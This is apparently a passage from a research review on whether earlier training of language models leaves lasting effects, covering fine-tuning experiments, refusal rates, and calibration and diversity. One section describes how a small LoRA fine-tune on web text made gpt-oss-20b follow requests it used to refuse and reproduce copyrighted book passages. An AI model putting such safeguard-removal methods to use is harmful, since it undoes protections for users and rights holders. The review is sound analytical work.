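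The Alpaca runs, meant to show what happens without a push in the opposite direction, returned the models to familiar data, because the researchers had trained every model briefly on Alpaca before the safety stage. The formula also has no term for the base model. It describes a push away from whichever kind of response the model currently gives more often, and if both kinds are equally concentrated, the push stops at an even split. It explains why narrow training is fragile but gives no reason to expect a model to settle at its base distribution. Applied to mode collapse, it suggests that further training on varied data could quickly make a dominant answer less common, though Huang and colleagues did not measure diversity.

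### The case of gpt-oss-20b-base

In August 2025 Jack Morris, a researcher at Meta and doctoral student at Cornell Tech, tried to turn a reasoning model back into a base model. He used OpenAI's newly released gpt-oss-20b, which reasons in writing before it answers. Morris told VentureBeat (2025) that prompts alone had not made it behave like a base model. After talking with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, he reasoned that a small update might restore the old behaviour if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights.

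Morris trained a LoRA adapter for gpt-oss-20b on ordinary web text from the FineWeb dataset, as described on Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b-base* page. The adapter changed three of the model's layers and had about 60 million trainable parameters, 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. Training took 1,500 steps of 16 sequences each. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", the new model continued with more quiz questions, as a base model might. It also followed requests that the original would refuse, and reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried.

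Morris claimed to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its original weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error, because OpenAI has not released the base model. Morris also trained the model to match FineWeb, which may differ from OpenAI's pretraining data. The book passages are better evidence that pretrained knowledge survived, because the model is unlikely to have learned them from a small sample of web pages.

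Some of the assistant behavior also survived the fine-tuning. The model sometimes still responded like a polite chatbot when a prompt was laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant, and it could still reason with the original chat template, though less well. A commenter on Hacker News argued that instruction training teaches a model both an assistant character and a strong assumption that every prompt belongs to a chat. On this view, Morris's fine-tuning removed the assumption but not the character. Another commenter objected that Morris had made an ordinary fine-tune and had not "extracted" anything.

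The commenter's distinction matters for calibration and diversity because Morris changed how the model continues plain text, while most users send requests through a chat template. If the model is still as overconfident and repetitive with the template, its base-like behaviour on plain text does not help those users. Neither Morris's model card nor VentureBeat reports calibration or diversity in either format. Applying the same procedure to a model with a public base, such as Olmo 3, would allow a direct comparison with the base.

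### Traces that behaviour does not show

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model still shows signs of its earlier training after its behaviour has returned to the starting level. They used base models with the same brief Alpaca training, to avoid the effects of earlier preference training, and fine-tuned them in three stages of 8,192 examples each. The first stage taught a behaviour, such as giving safe answers or writing positive film reviews, the second taught the opposite, and the third repeated the first.

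To compare models fairly, they began the third stage from a second-stage checkpoint whose behaviour score had returned to its original level, to within half a percentage point for safety and sentiment or three points for misaligned answers. They then measured the probability each checkpoint assigned to the first-stage data. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three random seeds. Values are log probabilities per token, so numbers closer to zero mean more probable text.

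| First-stage data | Base model | After 128 steps | After 256 | After 512 | After 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative film reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Misaligned answers | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |

The step counts refer to the first stage, and every checkpoint except the base model had also been through reverse training. None of these checkpoints returned to the base model's value. More first-stage training left the old data more probable, except in the misalignment results, which were noisy. The differences per token are small but add up over a long text. A 100-token safe answer would be about 30,000 times as probable after 1,024 first-stage steps as after 128, and a 100-token passage from a positive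 review would be about seven times as probable.

Models with longer first stages also relearned the behaviour faster in the third stage. Models with the same safety score can differ in this way. Suppose two models each refuse 30% of harmful requests. The first has ten equally likely refusals. The second, trained earlier on one of those ten, uses it for two thirds of its refusals and divides the rest equally among the others. The second model's effective number of refusals is 2.2 instead of 10, so a safety score can recover even when the diversity of refusals does not. In the simplified theory, training on the favoured refusal initially pushes the second model almost seven times as hard as the first.

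The jump from the base model to 128 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base model had not been through the reverse stage, which used similar text. Training on negative reviews probably makes positive ones more predictable too, since both discuss actors and plots. The rise from 128 to 1,024 steps is a better comparison, but longer first stages may also have required more reverse training before the score returned. Giving a model only the reverse stage, for the same number of steps, would show how much of the increase that stage causes.

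The reverse training also stopped around when the score returned to its earlier level. The results show that models can match in behaviour while their distributions differ, but they do not show how long that difference would last with further training.

### Matched models that later diverge

Lu and colleagues found a similar hidden difference between their six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, which behaved almost alike after SFT. They mainly compared a copy whose final 500 million tokens of pretraining were ordinary web text with a copy whose final tokens were safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them).

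Both copies then went through the same DPO on general preference data. The web copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The gap between them ranged from 3.3 to 16.2 points across three tests. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced the same pattern. Both copies learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

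The order of the training text mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points across the three tests when the safety text came last, and by 35.9 points when it came first.

The effect faded as the last window became a smaller part of the model's training. The safety copy's advantage was 9.1 points when the window followed 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point advantage varied so much between seeds that the true difference may be zero. Shrinking the window to 5 million tokens after 49 billion tokens of pretraining also removed nearly all of the effect, so the window's share of training matters, not just the amount of pretraining before it.

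These experiments show that tests after SFT can miss differences that affect the next stage. They don't show that preference training leaves such a difference, because Lu and colleagues varied only pretraining. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so a higher refusal rate isn't always desirable.

### Order effects between training stages

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* comes closer to the question by varying the post-training stages. In on-policy distillation (OPD), a small student model writes responses and a larger teacher model gives feedback on every token. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and Qwen3-14B as the teacher, and measured average accuracy on six maths tests and one science test.

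The student began at 18.9%. After 200 steps of distillation it reached 29.2%, or 35.3% if a short round of SFT on the teacher's solutions came first. Training with RLVR first raised the student to 38.5%, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4%. The paper presents this as a case where a stronger student learns less well. The earlier RLVR also had little effect on the final score, since the students with and without it started distillation almost 20 points apart and finished within a point of each other.

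Another experiment used RLVR as the last stage instead. Some students had first been trained by distillation and others by SFT on the same teacher's solutions, and both groups began RLVR with similar accuracy. After 260 steps, the distilled students scored between 38.5% and 43.1% and the SFT students between 33.4% and 36.8%. The gap was still growing at that point.

Entropy, the average spread of a model's next-token probabilities, can't by itself predict how well RLVR will go. The distilled and SFT students overlapped in entropy, and some SFT students with higher entropy than distilled ones still finished lower. Distillation may still have preserved more varied solutions for RLVR to explore, since models with similar entropy can differ in the diversity of their complete solutions.

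Together, the experiments suggest that the effect of earlier training depends on the type of later training. Distillation gives a model an outside target at every token, which can override the earlier training. RLVR can reinforce only solutions that the model already produces, so students that produce different solutions may keep diverging. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the preparatory and final stages used different sets of problems.

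### Weak and strong path dependence

Under weak path dependence, earlier training affects how quickly a model learns and where it stands after a fixed amount of later training, but enough of the same training removes the difference. Under strong path dependence, some difference remains however long the later training lasts. A simple curve for the gap *g* between two models after *t* steps shows how the two would look:

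$$g(t)=g_\infty+(g_0-g_\infty)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here *g*<sub>0</sub> is the initial gap, τ sets the speed of recovery, and *g*<sub>∞</sub> is the part of the gap that never closes. *g*<sub>∞</sub> is zero if path dependence is weak and positive if it is strong.

A single measurement after fine-tuning can't distinguish a lasting gap from one that is still closing. Suppose a post-trained model starts 20 points behind its base model on a test of diversity and is 5 points behind after both have had 20 steps of the same fine-tuning. If the gap shrinks exponentially toward a lasting value *g*<sub>∞</sub>, then after 40 steps it will be about 1.3 points if *g*<sub>∞</sub> is zero and about 4.1 if *g*<sub>∞</sub> is 4.

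If path dependence is weak, a base model and its assistant should reach the same ECE after enough training on the same questions, though the assistant may take longer. If it is strong, the assistant's ECE should level off at a higher value, or its confidence should remain worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For diversity, both models should eventually give the same valid answers in the same proportions if path dependence is weak, but if it is strong, some answers should stay rarer in the assistant even when the training data include them.

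Most of the evidence on lasting effects concerns other properties, as the table shows.

| Study | Difference in history | What it measured | Bearing on calibration and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Amount of earlier SFT | Training loss, sentiment, safety | Analogy |
| Huang and colleagues | Length of the first of three SFT stages | Likelihood of old data, safety, sentiment, misalignment | Analogy |
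| Lu and colleagues | Last 500 million tokens of pretraining | Refusal, instruction following, capability | Analogy |
| *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* | Preceding post-training stage | Accuracy, next-token entropy | Analogy, though entropy is related to diversity |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Base or assistant weights before Spectrum Tuning | Match to target distributions, distinct valid answers | Direct for diversity |
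| Karouzos and colleagues | Successive stages of Olmo 3 | Semantic distance between responses | Direct for diversity, but with no matching run from the base model |

The most relevant result favours weak path dependence. After Spectrum Tuning, assistants nearly matched base models tuned in a similar way. Strong path dependence could explain the small remaining gaps, but so could too little training.

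This near-equality is compatible with the traces that Huang and colleagues found. They matched models on a single behaviour score, so most of the distribution could still differ, and they stopped the reverse training early. Spectrum Tuning instead used thousands of varied sources and fitted the probabilities directly. Both results are consistent with later training removing the old differences that its data bear on and leaving the others in place.

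The closest evidence on calibration comes from Luo and colleagues, whose method worked almost equally well on the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of one Llama model. However, the method adjusted only a temperature and trained no weights. Damani and colleagues trained the weights to repair stated confidence after RLVR, and the results were weaker than with RLCR. But the two runs differed in their rewards as well as their earlier training, so the earlier training may not explain the gap.

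Strong path dependence is most plausible for behavior that the later data don't cover. Cross-entropy constrains a model only on the prompts and responses in the data, so many models can fit the same survey answers and still write different stories. More training on the surveys would not necessarily make the stories more alike, because a model that already fits the answers gets no further signal to change. An assistant could therefore show weak path dependence on survey questions but strong path dependence in its fiction.
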